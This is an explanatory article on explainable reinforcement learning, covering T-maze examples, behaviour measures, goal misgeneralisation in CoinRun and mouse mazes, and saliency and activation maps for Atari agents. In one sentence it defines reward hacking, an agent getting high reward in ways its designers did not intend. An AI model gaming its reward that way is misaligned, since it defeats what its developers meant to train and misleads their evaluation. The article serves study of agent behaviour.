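# Why the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents is hard to understand

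## What counts as the behaviour of a reinforcement learning agent, and when is it understood?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system, called the agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that depends on what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. No one tells the agent which action was right. Agents trained this way have beaten people at Go, chess and poker, and developers now use the method on robots, driving software, recommender systems and language models.

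Developers specify a reward rather than the behaviour itself, so they have to find out afterwards what the agent has learned to do. The agent's decision rule is usually encoded in a neural network, and nobody can simply read it off the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the research field that developed in response to this difficulty, mostly since 2017. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. This is partly because the studies try to explain different things, several of which can be called "behaviour".

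### One agent in one maze

A small navigation task is enough to define the terms. The maze is T-shaped and laid out on a grid. Its stem has three squares, the last of which is the junction, and an arm of two squares extends from each side of the junction. A pill lies at the far end of the left arm. The agent starts at the foot of the stem and moves one square at a time. Stepping onto the pill gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step gives 0.

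The *state* is the situation at one step, here the agent's square and the pill's square. An agent that sees only part of the state, such as the squares next to it, has an *observation* of the state. An *action* is one move. The *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run, from the foot of the stem to the pill.

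The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the pill collects its reward on the fourth move, three steps after the first, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the return, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

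The *value function* V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. At the junction the pill is two moves away, so the value there is 0.9. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy after that. Going left at the junction has a Q-value of 0.9. Going right takes two extra moves, one into the wrong arm and one back, so its Q-value is 0.729.

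Training has to find these numbers by trial. Saulières gives the update rule of Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, "max" takes the best action a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how large each correction is. Suppose every Q-value starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent reaches the pill, only the Q-value of the last move rises, to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the same path, the Q-value of the left turn at the junction also rises, to 0.225, because the turn leads to a square where one move now has a positive Q-value. Credit moves back from the pill one square per run. The rule contains no reference to pills, arms or turning left, so any regularity the agent ends up with is a by-product of many such corrections.

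One more quantity matters because so many methods for studying agents rest on it. The *visitation distribution* describes how often a policy visits each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The share of state s is found by multiplying the probability that the agent is in s at each step t by γᵗ, adding up the results, and multiplying the total by 1 − γ so that the shares of all the states sum to one. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the result as close to a plain count of visits but slightly "warped", since later visits weigh less. In the maze, the agent visits the start, the second square, the junction and the first square of the left arm once each, yet their shares are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729. The remaining 0.6561 falls on the pill's square if, as is usual, a finished run is treated as staying in its final state for ever at zero reward.

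The state-action version also counts what the agent does in each state: d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s). Nachum and Dai (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* that it is useful because the average reward over d(s, a) equals 1 − γ times the expected return. The visitation distribution and the reward function together therefore determine a policy's expected return. In the maze, only the last move is rewarded, and its share of the distribution is 0.0729, which equals 1 − γ (0.1) times the return (0.729). Two policies with the same state-action distribution have the same expected return, even if they would act differently in states that neither reaches. The agent above never enters the right arm, so what its network would do there affects neither its return nor its visitation distribution.

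### From single actions to behaviour

The left turn at the junction in one particular run is an action, and the whole walk to the pill is a trajectory. The policy covers what the agent would do in every state, including states it never meets. When people say that a car tailgates or that a chatbot flatters, they mean a pattern that recurs and makes up only part of what the system does, which is not quite the same as an action, a trajectory or a policy.

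Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL* (behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning), propose a definition for that missing level. They object that XRL papers use the word "behavior" without defining it formally, and sometimes as a synonym for policy. They start from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 analysis of behaviour as a disposition, in which a smoker is someone who is likely to light a pipe in certain conditions, whether or not they are smoking now. From this they take four properties. A behaviour is *action-based*, since it consists of actions the agent tends to choose. It is *recurring*, since it appears across many runs. It is *graded*, since a policy can show it to different degrees. And it is *scoped*, since it concerns only certain states or certain kinds of action. Their example is a warehouse robot that moves too fast towards human workers. The action is speeding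 up, it happens in separate incidents, its frequency and the robot's speed vary, and what the robot does while stacking boxes is irrelevant.

Their example of a music recommender shows most clearly why the existing levels are inadequate. The system has millions of songs to choose from and works well, except that for 10% of queries it plays *The Final Countdown* by Europe. Only that rate needs explaining. Asking why the system played the song for one listener doesn't help an engineer, because there may be nothing wrong with playing it once. A description of the whole policy would make the fault hard to find among everything the system does properly.

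Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys to see how the field treats such cases, and sorted the methods by what they explain. The table shows the number of methods in each category, with the category's typical question applied to the maze.

| What the method explains | The question in the maze | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it go left at the junction in this run? | 105 |
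| Learning | How did training lead to this policy? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which steps in this run settled the outcome? | 11 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |

Policies and single actions make up nine tenths of the total. Rachum and colleagues claim that none of the surveyed methods lets a user specify a behaviour and receive an explanation of it. This claim is limited, because they left out methods whose main purpose is to build trust, verify safety properties or summarise policies, and one of the three surveys, Saulières's, stops at papers from 2024. A later system, *TalkToAgent* (2025), comes fairly close to doing this. A user describes an alternative behaviour in ordinary words, such as a controller that only switches between two settings, and a language model writes a program that acts that way, so that the user can compare the outcomes. This shows the user what would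 happen if the agent behaved differently, but not why it behaves as it does. The gap that Rachum and colleagues point to therefore seems real, at least for "why" questions about a pattern the user has picked.

Rachum and colleagues define a *behaviour measure* as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with larger numbers for stronger showings of the behaviour. To measure tailgating, for example, one collects observations in which the car ahead is close and averages the probability that the agent does anything other than slow down. Whether the agent crashes does not affect the result. Measures like this one depend only on action probabilities for a fixed set of observations, so they can be computed without running the agent again, and they change smoothly with small changes to the network. Rachum and colleagues use this smoothness to suggest how existing methods might explain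 a behaviour, but they have not implemented any of the suggestions.

Whether such a number distinguishes two agents depends on how it is defined and which observations it covers. Suppose the pill in the maze is sometimes in the right arm. One measure is the average probability of going left over a chosen set of observations at the junction. Another is the probability of going left when the pill is on the left, minus the probability of going left when it is on the right. An agent that always turns left scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. An agent that follows the pill scores 1 on the second measure, and 0.5 on the first if the pill is on the left in half the observations. But if the chosen observations include only mazes with the pill on the left, both agents score 1 on the first measure.

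The results therefore depend heavily on which observations are chosen, and Rachum and colleagues admit that choosing them can be very hard. One driving policy may pull out to overtake when the next car is 20 metres ahead, and another when it is 10 metres ahead. A measure based only on the 20-metre scene gives the second policy a misleadingly low score for overtaking. Worse, a policy may never visit the chosen scenes, and its action probabilities there can be arbitrary.

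The definition is also looser than the four properties. It allows "any function" of a policy, including the expected return, which Rachum and colleagues give as an example of a measure over policies. But the return has no particular scope, and it depends on how the environment responds as well as on what the agent tends to do. The formula alone cannot separate a behaviour from a score, so a person has to check the four properties case by case.

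### Three tests of understanding

A behaviour measure shows how strong a pattern is, but not whether anyone understands it. Asking people whether they feel they understand it is a poor test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) points out that ratings of confidence or comprehension measure only users' opinions, and argues for measuring what people can do once they have the explanation. Three abilities are worth testing: predicting the agent's behaviour in new situations, naming the cause of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour on purpose.

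**Prediction** is the easiest test to set up. Gyevnar and Towers describe a version in which participants see a state and an explanation, then pick the agent's next action. In another version, researchers train several agents on different reward functions, and participants pick a given agent's goal from a list. Both are simple to score. But the next action may be easy to guess, and in a task of a thousand steps, one correct guess is weak evidence that the participant understands the agent.

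The situations must also be new. Bekkemoen's account of explainable AI includes knowing what a system will do in circumstances it has not met. In an experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, an agent had to pick up a reward in a room. It succeeded 96.5% of the time when the reward was in a familiar place, but 23.0% of the time when it was in a new one. An observer who had watched only the familiar cases would have predicted success almost every time, and would have been wrong about most of the new cases.

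**Naming the cause** of an agent's behaviour takes more than predicting it, since a correct prediction can rest on a coincidence. "It always goes left" predicts an agent perfectly for as long as the pill stays on the left. The same report tested two agents that appeared to behave alike in a T-shaped maze. When the experimenters moved the pill themselves, one agent still went to it with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, which is close to chance. The second agent had evidently relied on something that normally went along with the pill. Observation alone could not have revealed this, and the report finds that all six of the questions it studies likewise require an analyst to intervene and see what changes. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what the agent actually uses, as shown by such an intervention.

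People can take a test of this kind too. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their test with a small grid game in which the agent, a soldier, protects a villager from skeletons. Participants must say which change to the scene would make the soldier act differently, for example removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager three tiles closer. But methods that explain an agent by showing such changes give away the answer.

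Developers usually want, ultimately, to **change the behaviour on purpose**. Bekkemoen lists "how can I get the agent to do _?" among the questions that people bring to explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to intervene when necessary without understanding how an agent works. Knowing what caused a behaviour may not be enough to change it, however. Milani and colleagues discuss a method that records the training states with the most influence on an agent's decisions, but find it unclear how a developer should amend the training using that information alone.

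The reverse can also happen, as when retraining an agent on a wide variety of mazes cures a fault that nobody had identified. For a successful change to count as evidence of understanding, the analyst should say beforehand which change will work and what it won't affect. If the diagnosis is that the agent turns left because the pill was nearly always on the left in training, the analyst should predict that training with the pill equally often in both arms will raise the difference measure from 0 towards 1 and not change how the agent walks up the stem. That result would support the diagnosis, whereas a general rise in the score would be weak evidence either way.

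### Expert reading and rules of thumb

Most attempts to gain these abilities rely on an expert, a rule of thumb, or both. The expert may know neural networks and interpret a network's inner workings, or may know the task and decide in advance what to look for. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) takes the second approach. It learns readable logical rules that describe a policy, but a user must first define predicates for the actions and the main features of the environment, so the rules cannot include a feature that nobody thought to define. Experts' judgements can also differ. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to an agent's choice, and Milani and colleagues call the conclusions drawn from them highly subjective.

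A heuristic can flag some of the states an agent visits for attention, without anyone having to name a behaviour first. It may flag states where the visitation distribution has shifted between two stages of training or differs between two agents, given some way of measuring the distance between distributions. Or it may rank each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-value, a rule that Milani and colleagues describe, on the idea that a state matters when the choice made there matters. Neither heuristic is guaranteed to pick out the states that matter most. In the maze with the pill on the left, the gap is 0.171 at the junction and 0.19 on the last square before the pill, so the rule ranks the last square higher. But if the pill were moved, an agent that follows the pill and an agent that always turns left would act differently at the junction.

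## Why do the reward and the training record not settle what an agent will do?

As long as the pill in the T-shaped maze stays in the left arm, the agent that follows the pill and the agent that always turns left earn the same return in every run. We therefore can't tell them apart from the reward record, and more training in the same maze would not reward either agent for changing.

Two policies can also earn the same return while visiting different states, for instance by taking different routes of equal length. Because the return is a single sum, a policy can earn slightly less reward in one place and make up the difference in another.

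Training can produce a policy that pursues a wrong goal even if that policy earns slightly less than the best one, because training rarely finds the best policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that trains on many *levels*, meaning different layouts of the same game. In a small share α of the levels, pursuing some wrong goal leads to a poor return, while in all the others it works as well as pursuing the right one. Because returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, it could produce that policy. With α at 1% and ε at 0.01, for example, the agent could pursue the wrong goal in every level, including the 1% where doing so leads to a poor return.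 The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

### How an agent differs from an image classifier

An image classifier takes one picture and returns one label. An analyst can cover part of the picture, keep the rest fixed and see whether the label changes. An agent's action helps determine what the agent sees next, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next picture.

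Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its usual course. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent never gets back on course, an average of 37 of its 100 steps come at or after the first departure. A classifier with a 1% error rate has the same 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 pictures, but each mistake affects only one label, so it gets an average of one picture wrong.

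Many departures are harmless, such as a step backwards in the maze, which only adds two moves. But a departure can take the agent into states it rarely encountered in training, where its chance of doing something odd may be far above 1%. An analyst who studies only the last bad action may miss the earlier action that led to it.

A classifier usually learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, whereas an agent produces much of its training data by acting. In the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the agent played 256 steps in each copy of a game, and the training algorithm went over that batch three times to adjust the network. The adjusted agent then played the next batch, and so on for 200 million steps. An agent that happens to start favouring one route will fill its later batches with that route and have few chances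 to learn about the others.

An agent's behaviour is hard to trace to its source. Rachum and colleagues discuss a method that scores training records by their influence on a chosen quantity, using the direction in which each record changed the network's parameters. These scores may well identify influential records, but those records depend on how an earlier version of the agent acted. Part of the explanation therefore lies in a policy that no longer exists.

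Delayed rewards make the training record even harder to interpret. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that gives a reward only for collecting a coin, in levels that can last 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away still counts for about 82% of its full reward. When the agent gets the coin, a jump that saved it from a monster and a pointless hop on flat ground receive similar credit. Averaging over many runs distinguishes the useful jump from the pointless hop, but a habit that barely reduces the reward may survive training.

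Finally, since a policy gives only the probabilities of actions, the same agent can behave differently in the same situation. If a fault appears in one run in 100, someone who watches 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 runs. A single strange run is also weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves, because the agent may rarely repeat it.

### The coin at the end of the level

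Langosco and colleagues used the game CoinRun to show what can go wrong when the reward fits more than one goal. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the run. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably.

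The experimenters then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave the same result.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from reward hacking, where an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend, because an agent with a misgeneralised goal gets low reward.

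Training could not have distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". In the training levels, a reward for touching the coin would arrive at the same step as an equal reward for reaching the right-hand end, so every return and every correction to the network would be the same under either reward. The 100,000 levels varied in their layout and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so another million levels like them would not have helped. What the agent learned depended on which pattern its network picked up more easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this was "move right", which doesn't require recognising a coin.

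"Go right" was only one of several goals that fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the end wall, so the experimenters made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "go right" over "go to the wall". But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates value, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates, as some attempts to interpret CoinRun networks do, would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

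Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. A slight pull towards the coin is therefore possible, but it clearly does not determine where the agent goes. In one of Armstrong's levels, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

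Armstrong and colleagues presented ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. ACE was given images, but no rewards, from 50 of the new levels and compared them with what the agent had seen in training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained to pursue both got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person looked at two pictures and chose the coin, the figure rose to 71.70%. These are a company's results for its own method in one game, but they fit the diagnosis that the training rewards were consistent with both goals, so choosing between them required information beyond those rewards.

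### How much variety is enough?

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. Randomising just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicates the experiment and varies the coin's position over a narrower range. Its agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then generalised to coins placed anywhere in the level.

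Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether a little variety is always enough, using three grid games in which a mouse moves through a maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a square, so going to the dish usually works too. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards only by opening chests, but keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is a good strategy. They varied the share of levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

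| Game | Unintended goal | Variety that largely prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Go right | Coin placed at random in 2% of levels |
| CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Reach the end | Coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Go to the corner | Cheese elsewhere in about 10% of levels |
| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish apart in about 1% of levels |
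| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Collect keys | Many keys and few chests in about 10% of levels |

The share of revealing levels needed differs by a factor of ten between games that look much alike. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese somewhere within a region in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. So a developer can't treat the 2% from CoinRun as a rule. A developer also can't count the revealing levels without first suspecting what the unintended goal is.

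Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to address this by training on levels where the policy has high *regret*, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so a program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will choose more of these, even if nobody has identified the wrong goal. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is close to the lowest achievable, its return is also close to the best possible under any mix of levels.

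In practice the results were good but uneven. When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were revealing, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure, but ordinary sampling of levels did not. The strongest version, which could make small edits to levels and was given the exact best return in each, avoided the failure in all three games at every non-zero share of revealing levels tested. When it instead had to estimate the best return from past runs, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, probably because the agent seldom reached a high return there by chance, so the estimates were misleading. The approach also requires that developers can train in the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there, and neither is certain outside a simulator.

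### What earlier training leaves behind

Many agents go through several stages of training, and the last stage alone may not explain what they do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object. Another 96 started as copies of these and trained on a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times.

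The agents' choices in these new mazes were largely predictable, although nothing in the training reward required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

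Goals from the first stage also persisted into the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would favour red things more, and rings less, than one might expect. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents that finish training on the same task can therefore behave differently in other situations because of what they learned earlier.

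It is still hard to predict which features an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze where the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Both experiments used similar networks and tested navigation from images, so the difference probably comes from details such as the particular objects.

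Brown and Young offer a way to predict preferences from the training history. They simulate how a few numbers that represent the agent's goals would change during each stage of training, and they report that this predicts behaviour well, including for types of training history they did not use to fit the simulation. If that holds up, the reward record can be used to predict more of an agent's behaviour than CoinRun suggests, provided that one also knows the order of training and which features the network tends to pick up. But every object in their experiments was defined by its shape and colour. Someone who wants to predict a household robot's preferences would first have to work out which features are relevant.

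### Where exact answers stop

Some tasks are small enough to avoid these difficulties. In the T-shaped maze with the pill in either arm, the agent has to move in only 12 states, six squares for each position of the pill, so the whole policy fits in a table of 12 rows. An analyst can calculate the policy's return exactly and see what the agent would do in states it never visits, so they don't need to guess whether it follows the pill.

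Langosco and colleagues calculated exactly, for paths in a 20-by-20 grid, how likely each was to have come from an agent heading for some square rather than from a fixed rule that responds only to the type of square ahead. The probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for one that went efficiently to the wrong square and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The method thus distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the experimenters had generated the paths themselves rather than taking them from trained agents. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say it quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

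Computing the best solution to a task is also easier than checking what an agent will do in every case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute the best possible return in each of their mazes with a graph algorithm, but they had to run the trained mouse to find out what it did. In one maze, they kept the walls and starting point fixed and tested 122 positions of the cheese, which shows almost completely how the mouse behaves in that maze. They couldn't test every other arrangement of walls in the same way, because a 15-by-15 grid in which each square is either wall or open has 2²²⁵ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

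Beyond that size, developers have to rely on samples, which can give very precise estimates. With 50,000 levels, the 59.13% that Armstrong and colleagues report is accurate to within about half a percentage point. But that precision applies only to levels generated in the same way. Those levels all had solid walls, so testing more of them would not have shown what the agent does when it can walk through a wall.

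## What must an analyst know to read an agent's neural network?

Running an agent shows only what it does in the situations someone has set up. An analyst can examine its neural network to study what it would do in others, because the network determines its behaviour in those too. The network consists of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*, and the last layer produces a score for each action, an estimate of the return, or both.

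Researchers have three main tools for making sense of an agent's neural network. A map of activations groups the situations that the network treats alike. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affect the output. Attribution traces an output back to features in the middle of the network. Each tool requires the analyst to know something about neural networks, the task, or both, and the tools differ in how easily others can check the analyst's conclusions.

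### Maps of activations

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied agents that had learned to play three Atari games. They recorded 120,000 states from each game, along with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They then used a method called t-SNE to plot every state as a point on a flat map.

t-SNE turns the distance between two states' activations into a probability that the two are neighbours. It then moves the points around until the neighbour probabilities on the map match the original ones as well as possible. On the map, the probability for points yᵢ and yⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²). This falls off slowly with distance, which stops the points from crowding together in the middle. A reader has to know that nearness on such a map is informative, while the gap between two distant clusters means much less.

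The analyst also has to interpret the points. Zahavy and colleagues coloured them by features they had written for each game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so the ball gets above the wall and stays there. The features for Breakout included the positions of the paddle and ball, the number of missing bricks and whether there was a tunnel. The coloured map showed that the agent entered three clusters, stayed in them until it had finished a tunnel on the left, and then moved to clusters where it mostly kept the ball above the bricks. An analyst who did not know about tunnels would probably have struggled to say what the first three clusters had in common.

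Other researchers soon objected to how much the reader already had to know. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that non-experts find such tools difficult because they involve "expert-level concepts, such as embeddings", which represent data as points in a space. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) complained in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* that methods based on t-SNE use "game-specific human intuitions and expert knowledge in RL".

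*Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), an earlier attempt to avoid game-specific work, presents a method that clusters the points on a t-SNE map and models how the agent moves between clusters. It describes the method as fully automatic, but also as work in progress that still lacked quantitative results. Zahavy and colleagues give a fuller version, which groups states that lie close together on the map and in time, tries between 15 and 25 groups, and picks a model using four numerical criteria. None of 10,000 models with random groups scored better than the chosen model. In Breakout, the automatic groups agreed with the ones they had found by hand. But a person still had to look at the average image of each group and work out what the agent was doing there.

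The groups also depend on which numbers go into the algorithm. In a small test, Zahavy and colleagues had an agent walk through a maze to a ball and back. The outward and return routes overlapped, so grouping states by position mixed states from the two routes. They knew the task had two halves, so they fixed this by mirroring the coordinates of every state after the agent reached the ball. In the Atari games, they relied on the network's activations to separate such states.

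### Saliency maps

A saliency map covers a single moment. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the image, run the network again and measure how far the action scores move. These scores, called *logits*, are what the network converts into action probabilities. The saliency of the region around pixel (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where I is the original image, I′ is the image with that region blurred, and u gives the list of logits. Suppose an agent has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the saliency is 1. Greydanus and colleagues do this for every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 image, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, and then colour the image by the results. They make a separate map for the value estimate.

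Saliency maps can mislead by highlighting regions that don't affect the agent's choice of action. If blurring a region lowers all three logits by 1, its saliency is 1.5 even though the action probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe a related ambiguity in agents that output Q-values. Each Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so a region may be highlighted because it affects how good the situation looks, without affecting which action ranks highest.

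Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on a fault they had planted. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed the move a strong agent would make, and trained networks to copy that agent's moves. Control networks received random hints, so they had to use the game itself. The two kinds of network looked the same when they played, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% after ordinary videos to 58.1% after videos with saliency maps. This is encouraging, though everyone saw the maps second, and the planted shortcut was in a strip of the screen that had no other use.

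The maps also helped find a fault that nobody had planted. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not seem to track the ghosts they were supposed to avoid, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that an agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. The maps were useful here because the people reading them knew that ghosts matter, so they noticed that the ghosts were not highlighted.

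### Three experts and one agent's memory

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) puts both kinds of map into an interface for agents with a memory. The agent moved around a simulator based on the video game Doom and had to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. It saw only what was in front of it, so it kept a memory of 128 numbers, which it updated at every step. The interface shows this memory as a heat map with 128 rows and up to 525 columns, next to the agent's view and its path.

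Three experts in reinforcement learning tried the interface for about 35 minutes each. Expert 1 had designed both the network and the task, and was the main collaborator on the interface. He noticed two rows that were active while the agent looked for the sphere and inactive for most of the run. He took them to be flags that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the sphere. But the rows became active four steps before the agent picked up the pack, so they can't simply record the pickup.

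Expert 3 revised his interpretation of one row as he looked at more runs. After one run, he wrongly thought that it showed whether the agent had seen the green armour. After looking at others, he decided that it responded to either armour, and then added that it also seemed to show whether the agent had collected the green one.

The experts agreed that the agent dealt with one item at a time. Their agreement is some evidence, but Jaunet and colleagues present the findings as hints towards hypotheses, which the interface cannot confirm or refute. One could test Expert 1's idea directly by activating the two rows early and seeing whether the agent skips the health pack. We also can't learn much from the study about how an outsider would do, since the three experts included one who had built the agent. Even so, one expert felt overwhelmed at first and two had trouble understanding the options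 for sorting the rows.

### Testing claims by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour, but they gave further experimental evidence for only 3. Some claims were hard to test even in principle. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against this.

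An analyst still has to interpret the highlighting when it is automatic. Yang and colleagues built a network that learns which regions of the screen to emphasise. In a racing game, one of its two points of focus shifted from the road to the mileage counter when the agent had 13 cars left to overtake. The researchers compared this to a runner celebrating too early, although the agent kept driving as before.

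Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the game in a way that should leave the claim true and check whether it is still true. They did this with one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game, using software that let them set the position of each object. Changing the game's state gives the agent a normal image, whereas blurring an image can produce one that the game would never show.

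The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly built tunnel and aim the ball at it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright region of the saliency map with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

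In Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. All four changes lowered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so it depended on the score display. But the score remained about equally salient whether the drop in reward was large or small. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

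They also tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, a pattern they thought they had seen in the maps. They moved enemies closer and further away and found no such pattern. The correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.07 in either direction.

These results show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, not that the agents lacked the behaviours in question. The tunnel and enemy experiments measured the maps rather than the agent's moves, and an agent could dodge a nearby enemy without the map growing brighter there. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. This fits the Ms. Pac-Man case, where a map prompted a question and the answer came from the reward.

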